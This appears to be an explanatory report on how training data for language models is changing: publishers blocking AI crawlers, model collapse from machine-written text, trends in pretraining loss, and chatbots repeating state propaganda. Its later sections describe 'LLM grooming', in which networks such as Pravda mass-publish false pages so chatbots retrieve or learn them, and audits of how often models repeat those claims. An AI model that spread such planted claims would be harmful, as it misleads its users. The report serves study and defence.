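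Suppose reliable reporting makes up 5 of every 100 pages in a corpus, publishers refuse to supply half of it, and every refusal works. Reporting then makes up 2.5 of the remaining 97.5 pages, or about 2.6%. The developer can restore the share to 5% by using each remaining report twice, but the model would still learn about only half as many events.

Between 2020 and 2025, the share of FineWeb's text from outlets with high factual ratings fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. Withholding about 43% of that text would produce such a fall, and 48% of reputable sites disallow Common Crawl. Blocking could therefore explain the change, but outlets may also have published less, or Common Crawl may have sampled the web differently. Because these outlets supplied less than 0.5% of the text even in 2020, their absence would hardly affect averages across the corpus, though it would matter for subjects that nobody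 else covers.

The evidence of a political shift is weaker. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti classified about 15,000 sites using a score based on whether registered Democrats or Republicans had shared their links on Twitter. Of the sites with a balanced audience, 18.5% blocked GPTBot, compared with 7.3% of those with a strongly Democratic audience and 7.0% of those with a strongly Republican one. The share of FineWeb text from the strongly Democratic and Republican sites, which they call hyperpartisan, rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025. They also report much larger increases for a different pair of periods, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

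"Hyperpartisan" may also be the wrong word for many of these sites. The word pairs most typical of the Democratic group include "Student" with "Yale" and "Grants" with "NIH", the American medical research agency, while those most typical of the Republican group include "Jesus" with "God". The sites seem to include those of universities and churches, and more text from them does not necessarily mean more propaganda.

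### Why a refusal doesn't prove that text is missing

A robots.txt rule is a request, and some programs ignore it. PPC Land reports that 15% of the AI page fetchers that the company TollBit measured in Europe reached addresses that sites had disallowed. Fetchers often retrieve pages to answer a user's question, so the text they reached did not necessarily enter a training corpus. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two studies in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed the rules. Non-compliance therefore better explains the presence of disallowed text in AI answers than in the best-known training sets.

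Copies are harder to control. A newspaper's article may also appear on a partner's site that allows crawlers, in a forum post, or in reworded form on a content farm. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that text from a site that refused the training crawler could also enter the corpus if a chatbot fetches the page for a user and the company later trains on that conversation.

A publisher can license its site to one AI company and keep it closed to the rest. The Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post, Le Monde and several other newspapers allow OpenAI's crawlers but explicitly refuse other crawlers. A count of sites that disallow at least one crawler includes these newspapers, even though one of the largest developers can read them. Licensing brings publishers income and makes the loss of text uneven, because the companies that can afford licences keep access to good reporting.

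A refusal also has no effect on copies that Common Crawl made earlier. More than 20% of the FineWeb-Edu text collected before 2024 came from domains that by August 2025 had barred Common Crawl from those pages. Developers who download the dataset today still get that text.

Counts based on robots.txt can also miss refusals, since a site can refuse in other ways. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite research on C4, an older dataset made from Common Crawl. Robots.txt put only 5% of its text off limits, but the share rose to 45% when the researchers also counted websites' terms of service. Crawlers generally can't read such terms, so these refusals may have had little effect on what was collected.

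### Cloudflare's plan to block search crawlers

Cloudflare handles traffic for more than 20% of web domains, so a change in its settings can close or open a large part of the web to AI crawlers at once. Cloudflare (2025) reported in September that 3.8 million domains were using its service to say in robots.txt that they did not want their content used for training.

It was awkward for sites to refuse AI training by Google, Apple and Microsoft, because each company uses one crawler for both search and training. A site that blocked Googlebot would protect its text but disappear from Google's search results. Cloudflare's blocks on AI training had therefore not applied to these crawlers. On July 1, 2026, Lee and Becker announced in *Your site, your rules* that Cloudflare would judge a crawler by everything it did, starting on September 15. Customers who had chosen to block training would then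 also block Googlebot, Applebot and BingBot unless they opted out.

The plan put pressure on the search companies, but it would also have lost publishers some of their readers. On August 21, Cloudflare offered to let a crawler that combined search and training keep its access to sites that refused training, if its operator met four conditions. The operator had to respect the refusal, let sites opt out of AI summaries, show them which pages it had made available for training, and demonstrate that refusing did not harm a site's ordinary search results.

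The arrangement that took effect on September 15 was milder than the July plan. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) presents it as a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) explains how it works. A site can choose a setting called "Disallow AI Training", which writes the refusal into its robots.txt file. The three companies' crawlers may still copy the site's pages for search, while Cloudflare blocks crawlers that only collect training data, including those of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. About 17% of Cloudflare's sites had blocked training, and their blocks were changed to this setting. Sites can still choose a full block, which keeps out the search crawlers too.

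Publishers have to trust Google, Apple and Microsoft, which hold a copy of the page and promise not to train on it. According to Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*, Google and Apple already honour such refusals, but Microsoft doesn't expect Bing to support the robots.txt rule until early 2027. When a publisher chose the new setting in September 2026, Bing's crawler did not yet read the instruction not to use its pages for training.

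Cloudflare's default settings could also narrow the gap in how often reliable and unreliable sites refuse AI training. New customers who say they earn money from advertising now get the no-training setting automatically, while others start with no restrictions. Content farms depend on advertising, so those that join Cloudflare and answer honestly will refuse training, as newspapers do. Few misinformation sites had refused before, possibly because their owners didn't care about AI, but the automatic setting doesn't require them to.

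### What old archives can replace

If recent crawls contain too much machine-written text and too little reporting, developers can use older ones. Text collected before late 2022 contains very little machine-written text, and many publishers that now refuse crawlers still allowed them then. Developers already do this. For example, OPEN-1B dates from 2026, but the older of its two web collections draws on crawls from before 2023.

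The reserve is smaller than the raw totals because many documents are duplicates. CuraWeb's developers removed more than three-quarters of its 184.9 billion documents as exact copies. A developer who adds another old release to a corpus gets many pages that it already contains.

Smaller languages have much less training text available. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes a corpus of European Portuguese from Arquivo.pt, Portugal's national web archive. Extracting text from 71 collections produced 1.65 billion documents. Filtering reduced these to 731 million, and removing duplicates within each collection left 148 million. After further cuts, the finished corpus holds 41 billion tokens. That is over 50 times as much as an earlier Portuguese model used from the same archive, but less than 1% of the size of Olmo 3's main training mix.

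Old text also can't describe new events. It may even teach a model the wrong winner of a 2026 election, because thousands of old pages name the previous officeholder.

Adding old text also makes the corpus look cleaner than it is for recent subjects. Suppose 90% of a corpus comes from before 2022 and 10% from later, and 35% of the later pages are machine-written, as in Pew's sample of English pages dated after ChatGPT's launch. Machine-written pages make up 3.5% of the whole corpus, but the model can learn about later events only from the later pages, where the share is still 35%. If reliable outlets have also withheld half of their reporting, the old pages can't replace what is missing.

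Chatbots can retrieve some of what their training data lacks, but many reliable publishers block retrieval too. In May 2025, 45% of the reputable news sites that Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues studied used robots.txt to disallow ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for OpenAI's users, and 52% disallowed GPTBot. In December 2025, OpenAI removed the statement that ChatGPT-User follows robots.txt, so a newspaper that wants to be sure of keeping it out now has to block its requests itself. A chatbot that can't open the newspaper's report may answer from a site that copied it.

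## What machine-written text does to the next model

Developers can't remove all machine-written text from training data, so later models will learn from some of it. The most studied danger is model collapse, the damage that can build up as models learn from earlier models' output. Basic statistics can explain how it arises and what limits it.

### Copying a bell curve

Suppose a researcher measures the heights of M people and fits a bell curve to them. The curve needs only two numbers, the average height and the variance (the average squared distance from that average, a measure of spread). The researcher discards the measurements, draws M new heights at random from the curve, fits a second curve to them, and repeats. Each new curve is like a model trained only on the previous model's output.

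The standard method, maximum likelihood, estimates the variance from distances to the sample's own average. These distances are slightly smaller than the distances to the true average would be, because the sample's average is by definition in the middle of the sample. The estimate is therefore too low, on average by a factor of 1 − 1/M, and the error compounds. After n rounds, the expected variance is

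original variance × (1 − 1/M)^n.

With 100 people and 100 rounds, about 37% of the variance is left on average over many repetitions. A few repetitions that keep much more variance raise that average, and half of all repetitions end with less than about 13%. With a million people, the expected variance after 100 rounds is 99.99% of the original.

Dividing by M − 1 instead of M corrects the bias, so the expected variance stays constant. But Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that even then, if the sample size is fixed, the variance eventually shrinks to zero while the curve drifts away from the original. The variance shrinks because the errors multiply. A rise of 50% and a fall of 50% average out to zero, but a variance that goes through both ends up at 75% of its starting value.

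A small amount of human data in each round can stop this kind of collapse. If an average of 10 in every 100 heights come from real people, the expected variance settles at about 95% of the original, even with the biased estimate. With an average of one real height per round, it settles at about 66%.

### Why rare cases disappear first

*RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the loss of rare cases with a die. Someone rolls it ten times, then reweights it so that each number's probability matches its share of the rolls. There is a 16% chance that no 2 comes up, and a 73% chance that at least one number is missing. A missing number gets a probability of zero, so later rolls can't produce it.

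Facts can disappear in the same way. Suppose each new corpus is a random sample of statements, drawn in proportion to how often each appeared in the previous corpus. The fewer mentions a fact has, the sooner it is likely to vanish.

| Expected mentions of the fact in the first sample | Chance it is gone after one round | Chance it is gone after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 42% |
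| 50 | Practically zero | 0.02% |

A fact that appears only once in a corpus of trillions of tokens can still be lost. Thousands of such facts could disappear with hardly any change in the overall variety of the text.

Real models do more than count statements, and Shumailov and colleagues describe two further sources of error. A model may be too simple for its data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to two separate groups. Training may also fail to find the best version of the model. Either error can cause a model's output to include things that were never in the original data and to leave out things that were.

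Machine-written text loses rare material much faster when people generate it at a low temperature. Temperature is a setting in most language models. At 1, the model picks words with the probabilities it has learned, and lower values favour the likelier words. If two possible continuations have learned probabilities of 95% and 5%, the rarer one appears only about 0.005% of the time at a temperature of 0.3.

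### The experiment with Wikipedia text

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a language model from Meta. It has 125 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny by current standards. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the fine-tuned model write 64 more tokens after each block. This produced an artificial dataset the size of the original, which they used to fine-tune the next model.

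The paper prints sample outputs up to the ninth generation. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about church architecture, with some muddled dates. The ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles reduced it from 115 to 34. In runs that kept no original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points in later models. It was still well below 115, so these models had kept much of what they learned.

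In other runs, the researchers added a random 10% of the original text to each round, and the models got only slightly worse. That fits the bell-curve example, where a few real measurements in each round prevented most of the loss. But the researchers also trained these models for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original text may not explain the whole difference.

The experiment's models generated text with beam search, which made collapse more likely than it would be in practice. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation, so the models left out rare wording from the start. But the researchers made collapse less likely by taking the prompts from the original articles in every round and always continuing from the best-performing model.

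### Replacing old text or adding to it

Common Crawl's old releases are still available, so a developer can keep earlier text when new text arrives. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested how much difference keeping the earlier text makes. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories with 470 million tokens. In each round, the latest model wrote a new collection of the same size. They then trained a fresh model either on the new collection alone or on all the collections so far, including TinyStories.

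The models became worse at predicting the original stories when new text replaced the old, but stayed as good or improved slightly when the researchers added the new text to the old. This held for every model size and temperature they tried. After three rounds with all the text kept, the largest model wrote a coherent story about a crab that finds a shell. After eight rounds of replacement, it wrote phrases such as "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant".

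Keeping everything also gives later models more text to train on. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers let the replacement collections grow at the same rate. The models still got worse, although more slowly.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original TinyStories, so the experiment shows the benefit of keeping the starting text but doesn't compare human text with machine-written text. Stories at a kindergarten reading level also contain few of the rare facts that should disappear first according to the theory.

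Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the result with a linear model, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of d inputs. In each round, the previous model supplies the answers for T examples, with fresh random noise of variance σ². The error in the first round is

E₁ = σ²d / (T − d − 1).

If each round's data replace the last, the error after n rounds is n × E₁. If the data accumulate, it is

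E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times E₁. By round i, the newest batch is only 1/i of the data, so its noise shifts the model by only 1/i as much. The measure of error is squared, so that batch adds 1/i² to it.

| Error as a multiple of the first-round error | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| New data replace old | 10 | 100 |
| New data replace old, but each batch is larger than the last | 2.9 | 5.2 |
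| All data kept | 1.55 | 1.63 |

The original data make up only a tenth of the total after ten rounds and a hundredth after 100, yet the error stays within its limit. Machine-written text can therefore make up almost all of a corpus without causing runaway error, as long as the original text remains and machine errors are random.

But a limit on average error doesn't guarantee variety. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image models on photographs of faces. When they kept all the data, the error grew slowly and the generated faces still varied in major ways such as gender, but the models stopped producing details such as glasses. They also cite an earlier study in which a different kind of image model, trained on a much smaller dataset, deteriorated quickly even though its data accumulated.

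### Small shares and conflicting definitions

Machine-written text could still do lasting harm if its errors are systematic. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues proved for a regression problem that even a small fixed share of synthetic data, such as 1%, can stop larger training sets from improving the result.

Averaging heights again shows why. Suppose a share s of N measurements comes from a machine that is always wrong by a tenth of a standard deviation in the same direction. As a fraction of the variance, the expected squared error of the average is about

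1/N + (0.1 × s)².

Collecting more data shrinks the first term but not the second. If the machine supplies 1% of the data, the second term is one millionth, the same error as an average of a million clean measurements. If it supplies 24%, the result can never be better than an average of about 1,700 clean measurements, even with billions of measurements in the dataset. The size of the machine's bias matters just as much, and we can't work out from the theory how large it is for real web pages.

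Dohmatob and colleagues show that error may stop falling as a developer adds data. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' proof that error need not keep growing from one generation of models to the next. A developer could therefore face a constant handicap without any collapse in the usual sense.

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from such differences in meaning. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found four in use:

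- error that grows without limit
- output that shrinks to one or a few types
- output that becomes uniform
- growing traces of earlier models' mistakes

Their claim that keeping old data avoids collapse uses the first meaning, while the disappearing glasses are closer to the second. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) counted eight definitions of model collapse, some of which conflict. They argue that several of the most alarming predictions assume unrealistic conditions and that developers can easily avoid those outcomes. Schaeffer also worked on the TinyStories study, so the two papers are not independent, but the point about definitions still holds.

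### Which assumptions fit the web

Complete replacement is the least realistic assumption, since developers still train on old Common Crawl releases. Keeping all the data is closer to what happens. The TinyStories experiment is too pessimistic in one respect, because it added no new human text after the first round. By the best estimate, about three-quarters of the web pages with a reasonable amount of text in August 2026 were still written without a model.

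Old archives can't cover recent subjects, so for those the web is more like the experiments in which machine-written text replaced the original data. If the only newspaper to report a council vote blocks crawlers, a model may have to learn about the vote from machine-written pages that copied each other. A corpus can therefore avoid collapse overall while its information about particular recent events gets worse.

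Training budgets also limit how many tokens a developer can use, so adding new text can mean leaving out some old text. The developer doesn't have to prefer the new text, but if they favour recent or polished pages, the human originals may be left out of training even though they are still in the archive.

The laboratory experiments also fed everything a model wrote into the next round of training, while people on the web choose what to publish. A reporter may give a model notes from an interview, so the article contains information that no earlier model had. People may also reject or correct bad drafts. A content farm instead selects for clicks, which could make its text less accurate than a random sample of the model's output.

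Web text also comes from many different models, which helps if they make different mistakes. But if they share mistakes because they learned from much the same text, those mistakes act like the constant bias in the height example.

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that model collapse will disproportionately harm communities with little training text, because it removes rare material and makes training less efficient. They do not measure this effect, but it follows from the statistics. A fact mentioned 50 times in English may be mentioned only once in a small language, where it is far more likely to vanish.

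Developers can also try to recognize machine-written text and leave it out of training data. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) studies this in a mathematical game. A program receives examples from an unknown language and has to learn to produce valid new ones, while an opponent mixes the program's own past output into the examples. The paper identifies conditions under which strategies such as data cleaning, watermarking and output filtering work, and others under which they fail. On the web, a company that watermarks its own model's text could recognize some of it later, but would still need another way to recognize its competitors' text.

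### Machine-written text that developers choose

Developers make synthetic data on purpose, which suggests that machine-written text doesn't always harm a model. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports on over 1,000 language models trained on different mixtures of web text and machine-written text. The machine-written text included web pages that a model had rephrased and textbooks that a model had written from scratch.

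Training only on rephrased pages worked no better than training on ordinary web text. But when rephrased pages made up a third of the mixture, models trained on large amounts of data reached the same prediction error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. The best share of rephrased text was usually around 30%. Generators with more than about 8 billion parameters did not necessarily produce better training data.

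Training mixtures that included generated textbooks showed some of the patterns that model-collapse theory predicts. A likely reason they differed from mixtures with rephrased pages is that a rephrased page keeps the information in the human original, while a textbook written from scratch contains only what the generating model had already learned.

The same distinction probably matters on the web. A site that rewrites a newspaper article gives a future model another version of real reporting. But site owners don't choose their sources as carefully as developers do, so rewritten web pages may not be as useful as the rephrased pages in the experiment.

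These tests also covered only one round of training, so they can't show what would happen if the new models produced the next round of synthetic data. But they show that the machine-written share of a corpus is a poor predictor of its quality.

An outside check can make synthetic data more accurate than the model that wrote it. Suppose a model gets 70% of a set of mathematics problems right. If a checking program accepts 95% of the right solutions and 10% of the wrong ones, about 96% of the solutions it keeps are right. The program adds information the model didn't have, so the next model can learn from better examples than its predecessor could reliably write.

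The checker must not make the same mistakes as the model. If a second language model accepts 90% of the wrong solutions because it makes the same mistakes, only 71% of the solutions it accepts are right. The method suits computer code and mathematics because a program can run the code or verify the answer, but a person has to check an account of a council meeting against a recording or with people who were there.

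Even a perfect check for correctness can remove rare material. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard, and the model solves 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. If the model tries each problem once and the developers keep only the correct solutions, hard problems will make up a tenth of the collection. To restore the balance, the developers would have to run the model more times on the hard problems or buy human solutions.

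### Whether training data have become worse so far

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) is the published experiment closest to a like-for-like comparison of older and newer text. Patel and Han combined public training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public corpora from the same years, trained small models on the combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Replacing the 2019 corpus with the 2025 one reduced the computing needed to do equally well by a factor of 12. Better model designs and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

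So the corpora available to developers improved during the first years of cheap machine-written text. But the newer corpora are larger and better filtered, and most of their text is older than ChatGPT, so better selection could have outweighed any decline in the web. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, and they suspect that data quality matters less for larger models, which have room to learn from mediocre text too.

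### What the newest models show

If machine-written text had already made models worse overall, the newest models should predict text less well than earlier ones. OpenAI published relevant results of its own in November 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* by its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026). The paper argues that progress in AI depends largely on how well models learn to predict a very large body of text.

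*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. Each token of a test text is scored by the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it as the next token. The loss is the average of these scores, and lower is better. If a model gave two correct tokens probabilities of 50% and 25%, the scores are 0.69 and 1.39, and the loss is 1.04.

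OpenAI's pretraining loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, analysed the figures for 13 models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, what used to be a year's progress takes about seven weeks.

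These figures describe base models, before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so they are more useful here than the test scores of finished chatbots. Later training can greatly improve a model whose base has hardly changed. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had losses between 0.902 and 0.904 but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Such gains could raise test scores enough to hide damage from poor web text, but they would not change the base model's loss.

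The timing also counts against a general decline. OpenAI's loss fell fastest in 2026, when the web contained more machine-written text than ever. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss had changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Machine-written text was spreading quickly in those years, but the faster fall in 2026 makes it a less likely cause of the earlier slow progress.

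In *gw's Shortform*, a commenter on the forum LessWrong hypothesizes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that several delayed improvements then arrived together (gw, 2026). This simpler explanation fits both the pause and the recovery, which contaminated data alone would not.

The exact size of the acceleration is uncertain. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI used a small test set and changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can affect the loss if not corrected for. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve comes from the method of measurement. Still, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows that Anthropic's loss has also fallen over time. Two competing companies would be unlikely to report falling losses if their base models were getting worse overall.

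Neither curve shows how good the models would have been with cleaner text. Suppose better methods and more computing power would have reduced the loss by 0.20, but poor data added 0.04. The published figures would show only an improvement of 0.16, and nobody outside the company could see the damage. The results therefore contradict the claim that models are getting worse, but models could still be improving more slowly than they would with cleaner text.

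OpenAI's choice of test text also limits the conclusion. The company measured the loss on part of its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Because code follows strict rules and developers can check synthetic code by running it, a model could become much better at predicting code while it learned less about local politics. Private code is still a sensible choice for tracking progress, since a model is unlikely to have seen copies of it on the web. But each company uses its own code, so only the slopes of the curves are comparable, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article.

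The test may also favour newer models for a reason unrelated to their quality. If OpenAI's earlier models wrote some of the code in the test set, later models trained on similar output might predict that code more accurately. Training on machine-written text would then lower the measured loss.

Even on ordinary prose, a model's average loss would hardly change if it forgot rare facts, because the average covers every token. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a rare fact, and a new model gives those tokens a probability of 1% where the old model gave 50%. The new model has forgotten almost all of those facts, but its average loss rises by only 0.0004. At the rate of improvement that Cotra and colleagues calculate for 2026, general progress would offset that increase in less than a day.

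## Effects on later models' facts and values

A false web page can affect a chatbot's answers through retrieval or training, and the two differ in how quickly an error appears and how long it lasts.

Suppose a content farm falsely reports that a council has doubled its parking charges. A chatbot that finds the page through a web search can repeat the error immediately. If the farm corrects the story, or the search engine drops it, the chatbot's next answer may be right. In training, one page among billions usually makes little difference. But an error that the model does learn stays until the developer retrains the model, and it is hard to trace to its source page.

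With retrieval, a model can also make good use of a single reliable page. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the digital literacy expert Mike Caulfield describes false stories that only a Turkish source had debunked, and says a chatbot found and summarized the debunking. A model would probably not have retained such an article if it had appeared only once in the training data.

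### Machine-written pages among the sources

*Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) measured how often AI search tools rely on machine-written pages. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 English questions about politics, health or the environment, all from real users. About 9% of the answers cited no sources, so they probably relied on training alone. The rest cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract the text of 73% of them.

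Pangram's detector classified about 16% of those pages as AI-generated. The share was 7% for ChatGPT, 9% for Perplexity, 15% for Gemini and 28% for Copilot.

The true share may be higher. The detector made no mistakes on 400 test texts, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. If it missed the same proportion of the machine-written pages among those cited and wrongly flagged none, the true share is about 23%. That is still below Visokay and colleagues' estimate of 33% for English pages in Common Crawl. The comparison is rough because the two studies treat edited text differently, but it provides no evidence that these tools favour machine-written pages.

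Most of the pages flagged as AI-generated came from obscure sites. The 25 most cited domains, led by Wikipedia, received 24% of all citations but supplied only 3% of the flagged pages. More than 1,700 domains supplied at least one flagged page, and two-thirds of them supplied exactly one. Blocking the 35 domains with the most flagged pages would remove only a quarter of the total.

Allaham and Diakopoulos did not check whether the pages were accurate, and the detector's label doesn't show whether they were. Some flagged pages were in PubMed Central, the American government's archive of biomedical papers, where a researcher may have used a model to improve the English in a sound study. Others were on Factually, a site that describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool" and warns that "Accuracy is hard." Russell and colleagues found many more errors in AI-labelled newspaper articles than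 in human-written ones, which is some reason for concern. But we can infer little about medical papers from the error rate for small newspapers.

A model can also introduce errors when its sources are correct, and even a perfect filter for bad pages would not remove them. According to NPR, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. A small fraction of these claims were fabricated, and the rest lacked citations.

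### The dispute over the Pravda network

Some people may be publishing false stories specifically for chatbots to find. The Pravda network of websites republishes pro-Kremlin material in many languages. In a study for NewsGuard, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) put the network's output in 2024 at 3.6 million articles. Few people seem to read them. The Decoder reports that one Pravda site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Sadeghi and Blachez concluded that the network was targeting AI models instead of human readers, a tactic known as "LLM grooming".

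NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33% of their responses, refuted them in 48% and gave no answer in 18%, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* (2025).

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. In April 2025 they asked four chatbots the same 13 questions, four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Most of the answers citing a Pravda site included a warning that the claim was unverified or came from a known source of disinformation. About ten presented the claim as one side of a disagreement, which gives a false story more credit than it deserves.

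Alyukov and colleagues attribute chatbots' citations of Pravda to data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources hardly cover. Of the 34 answers that cited a Pravda site, 14 were to NewsGuard's very specific questions and 20 were to questions about details that only Pravda had reported. They also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions or its scoring rules, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it.

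The 5% figure has its own weaknesses. Each question accounts for 32 of the 416 answers, so one difficult question could have produced all 21 answers that supported a false claim. Two-thirds of those 21 came from Gemini. The study is therefore better evidence of when chatbots fail than of how often.

The two explanations are also compatible. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the network targets data voids, because it copies whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish, whether or not the Western press has covered the subject. But a network that publishes 10,000 articles a day will fill many voids even if it doesn't target them.

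InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation based on internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian organization under Western sanctions. The documents describe imitation Wikipedias and a project to create about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, partly to influence chatbots. At least three of the imitation Wikipedias existed before their hosting company blocked them. The plans are evidence of an intent to influence chatbots, but the summary gives no measure of their effect.

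### What the 2026 audits found

Later audits support the data-void explanation, although their main figures differ widely. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions based on 15 recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. The first page of ordinary search results left the stories unchallenged more often, so people who asked a chatbot instead of searching would have been slightly safer from them. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the ordinary results, and Bing's failed to debunk the stories most of the time. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use.

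The British think tank Demos tested five models on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organization under American and European sanctions. The test produced 3,000 answers, according to Miller's *AI Manipulation*. According to *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026), 16.6% of the answers treated the organization's claims as legitimate or endorsed them, and 52% rejected them in some way. Most of the rest discussed the subject without mentioning the sanctions. OpenAI replied that the tested version of its model had been available only to developers and had since been retired, so the result may not describe ChatGPT.

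The highest failure rate comes from an audit limited to data voids, which are subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested models on contested or false claims about such subjects from pro-Kremlin sites. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated the claims in about 70% of their answers, but many of those answers named the source or added a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers (28% of those that repeated it), and Mistral did so in about 34% (48% of those that repeated it).

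One question was whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. GDI says that it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Ministry of Defense and reported finding no independent confirmation. Mistral's eight answers to the question ranged from reporting no evidence of the capture to stating it as fact, so an audit that uses each question only once can get a different result by chance.

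| Audit | What the questions were about | What counts as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | Stories that the Pravda network spread | Repeating the story | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Pravda's claims, including some that the press had widely debunked | Supporting the claim | 5% |
| NPR | Recent false stories from three governments or their allies | Anything short of a clear debunking | About 25% |
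| Demos, in Nilsson-Julien | Claims by one sanctioned organization | Treating the claims as legitimate or endorsing them | 17% |
| GDI | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | About 70% |

The auditors chose difficult questions on purpose, so these figures don't measure how often an ordinary user gets a false answer. In all of the audits, chatbots did worst where good sources were scarce. NPR also cites a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, who found that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are few. Data voids will become more common if newspapers cut reporting, and a reliable publisher can also create one by blocking chatbots.

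But more reporting can't fill every void. An event that never happened has no coverage until somebody debunks it, and reporters don't normally write that a village has not been captured. When asked about such an event, a chatbot has to recognize that all its sources go back to one interested party, as Claude did for Volnoye.

GDI also tried excluding 191 sites from Claude's search results, where they had appeared for 30 of 34 answers. This removed nearly all of them, but the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed (10 and 13 of 34). The test was too small to rule out a benefit. One possible reason for the similar counts is that other sites carried the same claims.

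### How copies come to look like confirmation

Agreement between sources is useful evidence only if each source checked the facts independently. Suppose each site gets a yes-or-no question right 70% of the time, and both answers are equally likely at the outset. If three sites check independently and agree, they are right about 93% of the time. If two of them copied the third, the chance that they are right is still 70%. When rewriting is cheap, a single story can appear on dozens of sites in different words, and a reader or a chatbot may treat it as confirmed by dozens of people.

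The same problem affects training. A model learns to predict the text in its corpus, which usually doesn't show who copied whom. Suppose one newspaper reports that the council froze parking charges, and nine reworded copies of the content farm's story say that it doubled them. Even after the developer removes duplicates, the false version makes up 90% of the corpus's reports on the subject. If a thousand pages correctly name the winner of a presidential election and nine name the loser, the false version makes up only 0.9%.

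Real models don't simply reproduce these shares. They may learn that some kinds of page are more trustworthy than others, and the finished chatbot may decline to answer. But the example shows why facts that few people cover are the most exposed. Local facts start with only one or two reliable reports, and recent facts have had little time to gather more. Reliable newspapers are also much more likely than misinformation sites to refuse AI crawlers, so the corpus may contain the nine copies but not the one good report.

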